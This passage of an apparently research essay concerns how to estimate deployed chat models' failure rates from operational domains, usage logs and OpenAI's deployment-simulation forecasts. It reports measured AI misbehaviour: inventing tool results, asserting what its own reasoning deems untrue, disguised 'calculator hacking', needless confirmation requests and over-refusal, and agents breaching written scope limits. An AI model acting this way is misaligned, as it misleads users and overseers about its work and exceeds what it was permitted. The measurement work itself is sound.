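| *P*(*d* \| *u*) | What the user wants done | Only the messages, from which someone has to infer the task |
| *K*ᵤ(*w*₁ \| *d*) | How the user puts it | The wording the user chose, but not the others they might have chosen |
| *M* | How the model replies | As many replies as the tester cares to generate, even from an unreleased model |
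| *Q* | What the user sends next | Only reactions to replies that an earlier model gave |

Replacing *M* with a new model therefore changes the distribution of every later input, even if the users and their tasks stay the same. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues mention coding sessions that alternate between requests to write code and requests to debug it. A model that writes better code should receive fewer debugging requests, and those that remain may be harder. Records from the old model contain too many easy bugs and do not show how users would react to code the old model never wrote.

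Users may also change their first message once they know what a model can do. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports an experiment in which people assigned to the image generator DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people assigned to its predecessor, DALL-E 2, and the gap grew with successive attempts. So *K*ᵤ can also depend on the model, and *P*(*d* | *u*) presumably does too, since people bring harder tasks to a model that can handle them.

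A tester can avoid part of the problem by choosing a smaller unit. Williams and colleagues use a prefix, meaning a recorded conversation up to and including one user message, and have the new model write only the next reply, so they do not need to know how the user would have responded to that reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But the earlier replies in each prefix still come from the old model.

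Williams and colleagues measured the effect of using prefixes from an older model's conversations. They had GPT-5.4 continue prefixes from its own conversations and from those of GPT-5.2, and compared how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways. For the kind of misbehaviour most affected, the two rates differed by a factor of about 2.5. Other things also changed between the two periods, such as the season and the mix of users, so the effect of the old replies alone could be larger or smaller. The test also compared only two successive versions of one chat model, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that old prefixes would work as well for a model that can do substantially new things.

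## Can the permitted uses of a general-purpose model be written down?

A failure rate covers only the demands that someone has decided to count, so a tester has to choose those demands before estimating how often each one occurs. A carmaker can specify them by road, weather and speed, but the maker of a general-purpose language model would have to specify them by use.

### Khlaaf's operational design domain for AI

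In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the operational design domain from cars to AI systems in general. She objected that other researchers' long lists of possible AI harms do not show which harms apply to a particular system or how probable they are. Her domain has five categories, and an assessor considers all five for each hazard. One entry in her template concerns a program that looks for skin cancer in images.

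| Category | What the assessor records | Entry for the skin-cancer program |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, from a list of 17 that includes law, finance and human health | Human health |
| Users and agents | The people involved, including those who label data or check the output | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system through which the hazard arises | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | The groups at risk, by age, disability, language and so on | Race |
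| Assets | What the organisation has at stake, such as data, money or computers | Data |

The hazard here is that the training images represent some groups poorly. As a result, the program may classify a cancer as benign when someone uses it on non-white skin. The assessor rates the risk, recommends a remedy and rates the risk again, repeating this until the remaining risk is acceptable.

Khlaaf argues that without such a domain, the risk assessment of general models has become "intractable" because they have too many applications. Choosing one main heading from each of her five categories gives about 108,500 combinations, or about 6,400 if the application is fixed. She therefore wants a separate assessment for each intended use, even when several uses share a risk, since its causes and consequences may differ. She compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft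 design and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. She thinks it would be unproductive to begin by evaluating a model for every conceivable task.

The risk rating combines severity with frequency. Khlaaf's template rates the skin-cancer hazard 2B (critical and probable), but the B is only an illustration, because she leaves how to determine likelihoods outside the scope of her paper. A clinic where most patients have dark skin would face this hazard every day and one with few such patients only rarely, yet both would fill in the five categories in the same way.

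The categories are also more useful for classifying hazards than for classifying inputs. Anyone can check whether a vehicle is inside a military base, in daylight, at under 25 miles per hour, but the category "human health" doesn't determine whether an assistant should answer a question about the calories in a wedding cake. A tester needs a narrower description to decide which inputs to count.

### Assessing one application at a time

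In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024), Mock, Schmidt and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to describe systematically everything that a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks) might receive. However, they expect developers to state what an application built on such a model should do and which inputs it should accept. For example, a cake recipe lies outside the domain of an assistant that troubleshoots internet connections.

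Their other example is a language model that reads about someone flipping a coin and works out which side is up. Its domain contains descriptions of at most two flips. A program can enforce that boundary by counting the flips. The boundary of the internet assistant's domain is less clear, because a customer may ask whether last week's outage entitles them to a refund or whether they should buy a new router.

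Mock and colleagues give several reasons for judging the application rather than the model. No set of tests could show that a model "can do everything". Accuracy, fairness and data protection can conflict, and developers can't decide how to weigh them until they know what the application is for. The same function can also carry very different risks in different applications. For example, recognising people in camera images can be used to switch on a porch light or to run a driverless train. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that assessors can work out the hazards of a specific function from its task and surroundings, but for a generic model they would have to consider every function and every environment.

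Zhao uses the billing assistant again to show how exact a statement about one application can be. Zhao claims that a company should accept a given version of this service, for a stated population of customers, only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in one billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. A serious failure is one rated level 3 or higher on a severity scale written for this service. Examples could include giving materially wrong advice about a bill, disclosing private account details, or telling a customer that a dispute is resolved when it is not.

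In Zhao's hypothetical example, testers estimate the failure rate at 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%. The service does not pass because the upper bound exceeds 2.5%, although the true failure rate may well be below that. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give about these figures. With 27 failures in 1,500 conversations, the estimate would still be 1.8%, but the upper bound would fall just below 2.5% and the service would pass.

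Zhao can write this claim because the company has already decided what the service is for, which documents it reads and what it may do. The claim applies only to one configuration, so a new model, different system instructions or a change in customers may require a new assessment.

Assessing each application separately still leaves two difficulties. First, many applications share a model, so a fault in it can affect all of them at once. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a general-purpose tool will face more demands than any single application and so needs stronger assurance, which is also harder to provide. Second, an application can itself be general. Mock and colleagues, discussing a 2023 draft of the European Union's AI Act, note that a chatbot offered to the public would count as an application, though possibly a very broad one.

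### An open chat product

Zhao's claim is hard to rewrite for such a chatbot. The population is whoever signs up. A conversation about a billing dispute has a recognisable end, but one about someone's novel may not. The severity scale would have to range from clumsy rhymes to wrong drug doses.

A single limit would then hide the failures that matter most. Suppose 1% of conversations ask about drug doses, and the assistant gets all of those wrong and everything else right. Its overall failure rate is 1%, which is below the 2.5% limit. The company would need a separate limit for drug doses and would have to decide how many other kinds of use need one.

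Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing a domain into small pieces, though they have vehicles and similar systems in mind. Their micro-ODDs are narrow circumstances, each matched to a simple backup that engineers can verify. In traffic, the backup might be forward radar with emergency braking, and on a highway it might be longer-range cameras with a control that reduces speed. A detector recognises the current circumstance and selects its backup.

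A chat product could likewise send medical questions to one checker and tax questions to another. But the detector that sorts the questions must itself be trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby think a vehicle's detector might work without AI, or with AI simple enough to trust. Recognising a medical question in free text generally takes a language model, so the company would be relying on the sort of component it wanted to check. Some messages would also belong to several categories at once, such as one from a user who has had headaches since starting a new job and wants to know whether they can resign without notice.

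### Usage policies and the law

Companies that offer open chat products publish usage policies that list what customers may not do with a model, such as develop weapons or write malware. Like the carmakers' lists of exclusions, these policies permit everything they don't list.

A usage policy also differs from an operational design domain because it states what the company will tolerate, while the domain states where the system should work. A user who asks for a contract to be translated into a language the model handles poorly breaks no rule, but the translation may be useless. Conversely, a model may be able to write the malware that its maker forbids. Some rules also depend on the user's purpose, which a tester cannot always infer from the message, since a student and a poisoner can ask the same question about a toxin.

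The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses the concept of "intended purpose", which is closer to an operational design domain. The Act defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use that its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Zhao's billing assistant would fit this definition easily.

The Act also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The concept is useful because people will certainly ask a billing assistant about other things. To apply it, a provider needs some idea of what users are likely to do, but the definition doesn't specify how likely a misuse must be to count.

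The Act, by contrast, defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many downstream systems. It therefore identifies these models by their lack of a single purpose. Providers must document the tasks they intend the model to perform and any acceptable-use policies, but a task such as drafting text covers both love letters and eviction notices. Mock and colleagues report that lawmakers finishing the Act debated whether to treat all foundation models as high-risk, because the context of use was so hard to define.

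### Enforcing a boundary at run time

A chat assistant can decline a request outside its domain or pass it to a person, much as a car's driving system hands over control when it leaves its domain. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a filter that needs only examples of permitted requests. The paper warns that the filter may reject requests that belong to the domain, perhaps more often for some groups of users than for others, and may accept requests that do not belong.

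In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured both errors with 21 narrow assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. They wrote the permitted and forbidden behaviour into each assistant's system instructions. Their English test set had 50 suitable questions for each assistant and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects.

| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Unrelated questions refused |
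|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |

All these models are more than a year old, and the strongest already did well. Models with public weights mostly did worse. When Lei and colleagues disguised the unrelated questions as suitable ones, most models refused far less often.

A company cannot judge its filter from the two error rates alone, because how well the filter works in use also depends on how often people stray from the topic. Suppose 2% of the requests to an assistant are unrelated to its purpose, and it makes errors at GPT-5's rates. Out of 10,000 requests, it correctly refuses about 197 and wrongly answers about 3. It also refuses about 93 legitimate requests, so nearly a third of its refusals are mistakes. If half of all requests were unrelated, only about 1% of its refusals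 would be mistakes.

An exam question put to a bank's assistant is an easy case because the whole request is outside the domain. In real use, a single request often has both permitted and forbidden parts. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, examined 1,000 cases from chatbots in use and found that 47.6% involved more than one of the organisation's policies. The chatbots were about three times as likely to make a mistake on these cases. For example, a company may allow its assistant to describe its products but forbid personal medical advice. If a customer with diabetes asks which lunch to order, the assistant should describe the food without giving medical advice.

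Liu and colleagues then built tests of this kind for 30 invented companies. Five models made errors on 2.4% to 4.2% of requests when only one policy applied, and on 15.9% to 49.3% when the same requirements applied together. Across nine models, the error rate when requirements applied together was 33.1%. The automatic judge rarely marked correct responses as errors but missed about 30% of the errors that people found, so the true error rates on these tests are probably higher.

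The researchers chose these requests to expose failures, so customers would experience different failure rates. To measure the effect of this choice, the researchers also had a language model write test requests from the companies' policies without further guidance. The two chatbot models they tested failed on 4.0% of those requests. With the full method, which picks combinations of policies and aims each request at a particular kind of mistake, the same models failed on 31.9%. Both sets of requests concerned the same companies and passed the same checks, so the description of the domain did not determine the failure rate.

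For agents, the boundary has to cover actions as well as requests. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on eight models in 30 simulated security assignments. Each assignment had written limits and was designed so that the agent could reach its goal only by breaking them. Depending on the model, the agents stayed within the limits in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Agents that also had a permitted route would presumably break the limits less often.

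Stronger guarantees are possible if the domain is narrow. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair the main model with a small guide model that has learned only from text within the domain. Let *L*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the main model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and *G*(*y*) the probability of the same reply under the guide, which never sees the prompt. The system draws a reply of *N* tokens (short pieces of text) from the main model and accepts it only if

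*L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · *G*(*y*)

where *k* sets how strict the test is. If the reply fails, the system draws another, and after *T* failed draws it declines to answer. A single draw can therefore return a particular reply *y* with a probability of at most 2ᵏᴺ · *G*(*y*), and *T* draws give

probability of reply *y* ≤ *T* · 2ᵏᴺ · *G*(*y*), whatever the prompt.

An attacker can change *x* but cannot affect the right-hand side, so the guarantee is much stronger than a test result, which covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

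However, the cap applies to each reply separately, and there are too many off-topic replies to list them all and add up their caps. In practice, Emde and colleagues certify a system against a finite sample of off-topic replies. In their example, a service receives ten requests a second and its owner could tolerate one reply from such a sample per year, which they translate into a cap of about one in a billion.

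The method was tried on Shakespeare's plays, computer-science news and medical questions. In each case, the guide's training text in effect defines the domain. The guide for a general-purpose assistant would have to be trained on text about nearly everything people write about, and hardly any reply would then be unusual enough to reject.

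## What do usage logs show about inputs, and what do they miss?

Even if a company can't list every permitted use of its chat assistant, it can measure how people use it. Usage logs, the stored records of real conversations, are the most direct evidence available about inputs. OpenAI and Anthropic publish statistics from their logs, and researchers have made a few collections of conversations public.

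### The main records

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations from personal accounts. In 49% of messages, people asked for information or advice. In 40% they wanted ChatGPT to do something, such as draft a letter or write a program, and the other 11% were mostly personal reflection and play. About 30% of use was for work. OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular publication, Signals. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), last updated in October, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026.

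*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) analysed a random sample of one million conversations with Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat assistant. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10%, and writing, research and education made up 6% to 10% each. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use Claude at work and elsewhere. Its latest edition (Anthropic, June 2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations accounted for 17%, documents and reports for 15%, and code and other technical work for about a sixth. These are shares of outputs, so they describe the inputs only indirectly.

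WildChat is the largest public collection of chatbot conversations. Its extended release, WildChat-4.8M, runs from April 2023 to July 2025 and comes from people who received free access to a chatbot in return for letting researchers record their conversations, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). Each record contains the full conversation, so a tester can read the requests and send them to another model. LMSYS-Chat-1M is an older set of a million conversations, collected in 2023 from websites where visitors try out and compare models.

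Researchers can also pay people for their chat histories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) obtained 202,590 conversations this way from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. All the participants did paid online micro-work and two thirds were men, so the results describe these workers rather than the four countries' populations.

### From conversations to frequencies

Companies do not want their staff to read private conversations, so they have software sort them. Anthropic's tool was called Clio until the company renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

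1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. A second program converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the answers into groups.
3. A language model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a description.
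4. The tool drops every group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A language model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

The frequency of a use is the share of sampled conversations in its group. When Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, it recovered the categories with 94% accuracy.

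Suppose someone asks for a chilli recipe with less potassium because their father has kidney disease. The summary might be "adapt a recipe to a medical diet", and the published group might be "recipes and meal planning". A tester who sees only the group's title would probably write an ordinary recipe request, which wouldn't test whether the assistant's recipe accounts for the high potassium content of beans. The published shares give a coarse version of *P*ᵤ(*d*), how often people want each thing, but no information about *K*ᵤ(*w* | *d*), how they ask for it.

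The minimum group size removes rare uses. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of such a minimum. In a sample of one million, that would hide any group making up less than 1 in 20,000 conversations. Anthropic used samples of about 250,000 for a 2026 pilot with outside researchers, where the same minimum would hide any group below 1 in 5,000. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says future studies will substantially raise the minimum number of users. A rare request can also end up in a larger group whose title doesn't mention it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their tool is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic can see more than it publishes, because for safety investigations it switches off the minimum and lets a few authorised employees trace results to accounts.

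OpenAI instead uses a fixed list of categories. According to its *Download data and methodology*, software removes identifying details from each message, and a small model, GPT-5-mini, labels the message using up to ten earlier messages as context. OpenAI then adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out what one person wrote. The fixed list makes the months comparable, but a use that nobody foresaw will be counted under an existing category.

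Both methods depend on a model's judgement, and small errors matter most for rare categories. Suppose 0.1% of conversations concern drug doses, and the model correctly labels all of these but also puts 0.5% of the other conversations in that category. The published share would be about 0.6%, six times the true one. The wording of the question can cause such errors. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation and don't let it answer "nothing", Claude will report a fault in every one. In the pilot, the company withheld all the answers to one question from researchers at Oxford because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups.

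### Who is missing

Every record leaves out some users and some kinds of input.

| Record | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Signals, from OpenAI | Personal ChatGPT accounts | Business accounts, the coding agent Codex, users who opted out of training, declared minors, deleted chats, banned accounts |
| ChatGPT sample of Williams and colleagues | About 1.3 million conversations, August 2025 to March 2026 | Opt-outs, Temporary Chats, OpenAI staff, Enterprise, API and Codex traffic, conversations with attached files |
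| Pilot studies, from Anthropic | Personal Claude accounts, April and May 2026 | Team, Enterprise and API customers; small groups |
| WildChat-4.8M | Visitors who agreed to recording | Everyone else; in the non-toxic version, chats flagged as toxic |

API traffic is what other companies' software sends to a model, and it may look nothing like chat. For example, a program that sorts insurance claims can send the same instructions thousands of times an hour, each time with a different claim. The Economic Index includes API traffic, but only what customers send directly to Anthropic. OpenAI says its figures probably underrepresent business and technical use.

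The missing files are a different kind of gap, because the sample includes the users but not all of their inputs. An attached 60-page contract is a far longer input than a typed question about contracts, and the model may fail on it for different reasons.

People also choose what to have recorded. They probably use Temporary Chats, which don't appear in their history, for subjects they would rather keep private, and some would probably never ask about an infection or a debt on a website that publishes its conversations. A tester can correct for a shortage of older users by giving their conversations more weight, if the sample includes some and their ages are known. But weighting can't restore the questions people didn't ask because of the logging, since no log contains them.

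Removing banned accounts and toxic chats makes the records safer to publish, but it also takes out many of the requests safety testers most want to see. A failure rate for dangerous requests calculated from the remaining records could be far too low.

### Why two sources disagree

In OpenAI's 2025 study, 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*. The comparable figure for Claude is about a sixth of conversations. If an assistant made a serious error in 1% of programming requests and none elsewhere, its overall failure rate would be 0.04% with ChatGPT's share of programming and 0.17% with Claude's.

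Some of this gap could come from counting messages in one case and conversations in the other. But for that to explain the whole gap, programming conversations would need to average less than a quarter as many messages as other conversations, which is hard to believe. The definitions also differ, since OpenAI classified messages by topic and Anthropic classified conversations by what they produced. In addition, the Claude figure is a year newer.

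ChatGPT's low share of coding conversations is probably due mostly to who uses it. Tamkin and colleagues applied one method to Claude.ai, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations in each. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's own models, so the model alone can't explain ChatGPT's lower share. A free research website in 2023 presumably attracted a higher proportion of programmers than the ChatGPT app, which hundreds of millions of people had on their phones by 2025.

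The logs agreed on coding but differed on other uses. WildChat had many requests for prompts to feed to image generators, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that tested what the models could and would do, as one would expect on a site for comparing them. The outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot could not read Claude conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

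### Estimating the unseen share

A tester with access to a company's full logs can take a sample of conversations and estimate how much traffic belongs to categories missing from it. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a sample of a million conversations is sorted into fine categories, and 2,000 of those categories contain exactly one conversation each. A conversation removed at random has a 0.2% chance (2,000 in 1,000,000) of being the only one in its category, in which case the category is missing from the remaining 999,999. The next conversation to arrive is in almost the same position as the removed one, so it has about a 0.2% chance of belonging to a category that the sample doesn't contain.

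In symbols, let *pᵢ* be the probability of category *i* and *n* the number of conversations. Then

expected share of traffic in unseen categories = Σ *pᵢ* (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ

expected number of categories seen once = *n* Σ *pᵢ* (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing the second line by *n* gives the first, apart from one factor of (1 − *pᵢ*), which is very close to 1 for any rare category.

A 0.2% share can amount to many messages. ChatGPT received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to aivancity, a French school of AI and business. If 0.2% of those were of unseen kinds, that would be about 5 million a day.

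The estimate requires independent draws from traffic that doesn't change. If one user asks for crossword clues in Old Norse 30 times, that category no longer counts as seen once. Sampling one conversation per user would be better, although the result would then describe users rather than traffic. A model that misclassifies ordinary conversations can also add categories that no real conversation belongs to. Finer categories will produce more categories seen only once and a larger unseen share, so the estimate can't be interpreted without the list of categories. Outsiders can't calculate it from published statistics, because the minimum group size removes the categories seen only once, which the method needs to count.

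### Bounding the effect of new uses

The unseen share doesn't tell us how often the model fails there. Without any information about that, a tester can still calculate the best and worst cases. Let *f* be the failure rate measured on known traffic, ε the share of future traffic that is new, and *g* the unknown failure rate on the new part. If the rest of the traffic stays as it was,

failure rate = (1 − ε) · *f* + ε · *g*

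Since *g* must be between 0 and 1, the failure rate must be between (1 − ε) · *f* and (1 − ε) · *f* + ε. For a model that fails 10 times per 100,000 conversations on known traffic, the limits are:

| Share of traffic that is new | Lowest rate per 100,000 | Highest rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10.0 | 20 |
| 0.2% | 10.0 | 210 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 1,010 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 5,010 |

If only 1% of traffic moves to a new use, the overall failure rate could therefore be about a hundred times the measured one. That limit assumes the model fails on every new input, which would rarely happen, so the true rate will usually be much lower, but the old logs don't show how much lower. Even rough tests of the new use can help a great deal. If they establish that the model fails on at most 1% of the new inputs, the highest possible overall rate, still with 1% new traffic, falls from 1,010 to about 20 failures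 per 100,000 inputs.

The same formula applies to groups missing from a log. If business customers sent 20% of all traffic and nobody had sampled it, the upper limit for the whole service would be slightly over 20%, which is too high to be useful. The tester would have to get data on those customers or restrict the claim to personal accounts.

### How fast use changes

Usage varies with the time of day, the day of the week and the time of year. In the June 2026 Economic Index, personal use rose from around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier editions used seven-day samples, and the sample for the March report (Anthropic, 2026) ran from 5 to 12 February,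 well before the deadline.

The tester doesn't need a worst-case bound for a change like this if they have measured the failure rate for each category separately. Suppose tax questions are normally 0.5% of traffic, and the assistant fails on 1% of them and on 0.005% of everything else. The overall failure rate is then about 0.01%. If the share of tax questions rises eightfold to 4%, the overall rate rises to about 0.045%, even though the assistant is no worse at tax questions than before.

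Other changes in usage last. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from about half in June 2024 to about 73% in July 2025. Work messages more than tripled, but other messages grew about eightfold. Over roughly the same period, according to aivancity, searching for information rose from 14% to 24% of messages, and writing fell from about 36% to 24%. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% of traffic in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, so use was spreading over more tasks.

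New features bring new inputs. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, and by August OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) described multimedia as the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Individual users' inputs also change over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of new accounts and found that after six months people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Traffic to a service with many recent customers will therefore probably change even if nobody else joins.

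Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more over the months a model was in service than they changed when the next model replaced it. Changes to the system instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period, which covers more seasons, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

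### When an estimate should lapse

As with the billing assistant, a new model or a change in customers can make an estimate outdated. Zhao adds another cause, changes in measurement, which can happen while everything else stays the same. For Signals, OpenAI used to pick one message from each sampled conversation. When it began to sample individual messages instead, some of the reported shares changed.

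A company can use the mixture bound to decide when gradual changes in usage have made its failure estimate out of date. Suppose it measures 10 failures per 100,000 requests and will tolerate 100. If it knows nothing about how the model handles new uses, it should stop relying on the estimate once 0.09% of traffic is new, because the failure rate would reach the limit if the model failed on every new request. If tests show that the model fails on at most 1% of new requests, the company can wait until about 9% of traffic is new. Either way, it has to keep sampling current conversations and counting those that fit none of the old categories.

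The first threshold is so strict that a popular assistant might cross it within weeks of a major release. A company could relax the threshold by testing new uses as they appear, or it could give the estimate a short expiry date. An expiry date alone is a poor substitute for monitoring, because a feature launched the day after the assessment can quickly change the traffic.

### Deliberate attackers

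All these calculations assume that people choose requests to meet their own needs, such as filing taxes or planning dinner, and not because the model fails on them. Attackers, however, try many inputs and keep using the ones that work, so the frequency of an attack depends on whether it succeeds.

Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude.ai to produce keywords for search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they formed a large cluster on the same topic, from many accounts, which revealed the network. Anthropic then removed it. The frequency of this use should have dropped to nearly nothing after the ban, at least until the operators opened new accounts, so logs from either period would have been a poor guide to its frequency in the other.

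The frequency of an attack in usage logs can change quickly. A way around a model's safeguards may appear in one conversation in a million while only one person knows it. Once that person posts it on a forum, thousands may try it the same day, and a script can send it repeatedly. If the company blocks it, attackers will look for a variation. The logs also record only what people tried against the defences of the time. A type of attack may be absent because nobody wants to carry it out, or because a filter made it pointless, in which case removing the filter could bring it back.

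A company can still use a count of last month's attacks to decide how many moderators to employ. Some crude attempts, such as pasting in an old trick from the internet, may arrive at a fairly steady rate. But an attacker who has found an input that works every time can make the model fail on all of their traffic, and they decide how much to send. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate argument, which needs a threat analysis as well as a reliability estimate.

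## Does replaying logged conversations predict how often a new model will fail?

When a company is about to replace a chat model, the old model's logs already contain a large sample of what people will ask the new one. The company can have the new model write the next reply in each logged conversation and count the failures. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll described an earlier version, called production evaluations, on the company's alignment blog in December 2025. Williams and colleagues then tested deployment simulation on four successive GPT-5 models, using a slightly revised version of the earlier list of misaligned behaviours.

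### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. The tester samples prefixes (conversations cut off after one user message) at random from recent use of the current model.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
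4. The tester adds any new kinds to the list, fixes a grading procedure for each kind, and counts how often each one occurs. These frequencies are the forecast.
5. After the release, the tester applies the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compares the results.

Williams and colleagues write *X*→*Y* for model *X* replying to prefixes from conversations with model *Y*, so 5.4→5.2 means that GPT-5.4 continues conversations people had with GPT-5.2. Let *D*ʏ(*h*) be the probability of prefix *h* in conversations with *Y*, and *F*ₓ(*h*) the probability that *X*'s reply to it contains a given kind of failure. Then

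forecast: *r*(*X*→*Y*) = Σ *D*ʏ(*h*) · *F*ₓ(*h*)

rate after release: *r*(*X*) = Σ *D*ₓ(*h*) · *F*ₓ(*h*)

with both sums over all prefixes. These are failure rates of the same form as the invoicing program's, with a prefix as the demand. But nobody has to write out *D*ʏ or sort the requests into categories, because a random sample from the logs already contains each kind of request about as often as users make it. In effect, the company tests against an operational profile that it has never described. The profile covers only the traffic in the sample.

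The study tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly misaligned conduct, such as inventing a search result or claiming to have finished work that was not done. GPT-5 graded every reply. For misaligned conduct, it also read the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning written before the reply.

The same grader labelled the simulated and the real conversations, so a good match between them does not rule out grading errors. If the grader misses half of all harassment in both sets, the forecast can exactly match the rate the grader finds and still be half the true rate.

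### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The main test was on GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes came from about 700,000 conversations between 12 and 26 March. Forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective and used the rest of the 1.3 million conversations, about 200,000 from each of three deployments.

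OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and actual rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The correlation across 60 pairs of rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

Those results are less impressive than they sound, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and any forecast that gets this roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change and reuses GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

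The two forecasts do differ for particular kinds of failure. Rates here are per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of failure | Simulation | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
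| Stating as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. GPT-5.4 misreported its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2 had, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. A company that assumed the old rate would not have expected the increase. The last row is the worst failure. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A company relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear.

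For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. If *K* of *N* replies fail and the forecast was *p*, the score is

−[*K* · log *p* + (*N* − *K*) · log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and lower is better. The simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the old rates. To test the difference, they calculated how often a result at least as favourable to the simulation would arise if each kind of failure were equally likely to favour either method. The answer was 66% of the time (*p* = 0.66), so the study gives no support for the hypothesis that simulation beats assuming no change.

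This score gives most weight to common failures, and the result depends heavily on a few of them. Without its poor forecast for untrue statements (the sixth row of the table), the simulation would have been ahead on average. The registered GPT-5.2 rate for the same kind of failure was 74 per 100,000 because of a copying mistake. It was corrected to 267.7, which is much closer to what happened. Even with the mistake, which favoured the simulation, *p* was 0.20.

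### Comparison with hard prompts

OpenAI usually tests for disallowed content with hard prompts, which are real conversations selected because earlier models misbehaved in them. To convert the test scores into failure rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each kind of failure, on logarithmic scales, to the scores and actual failure rates of three earlier models.

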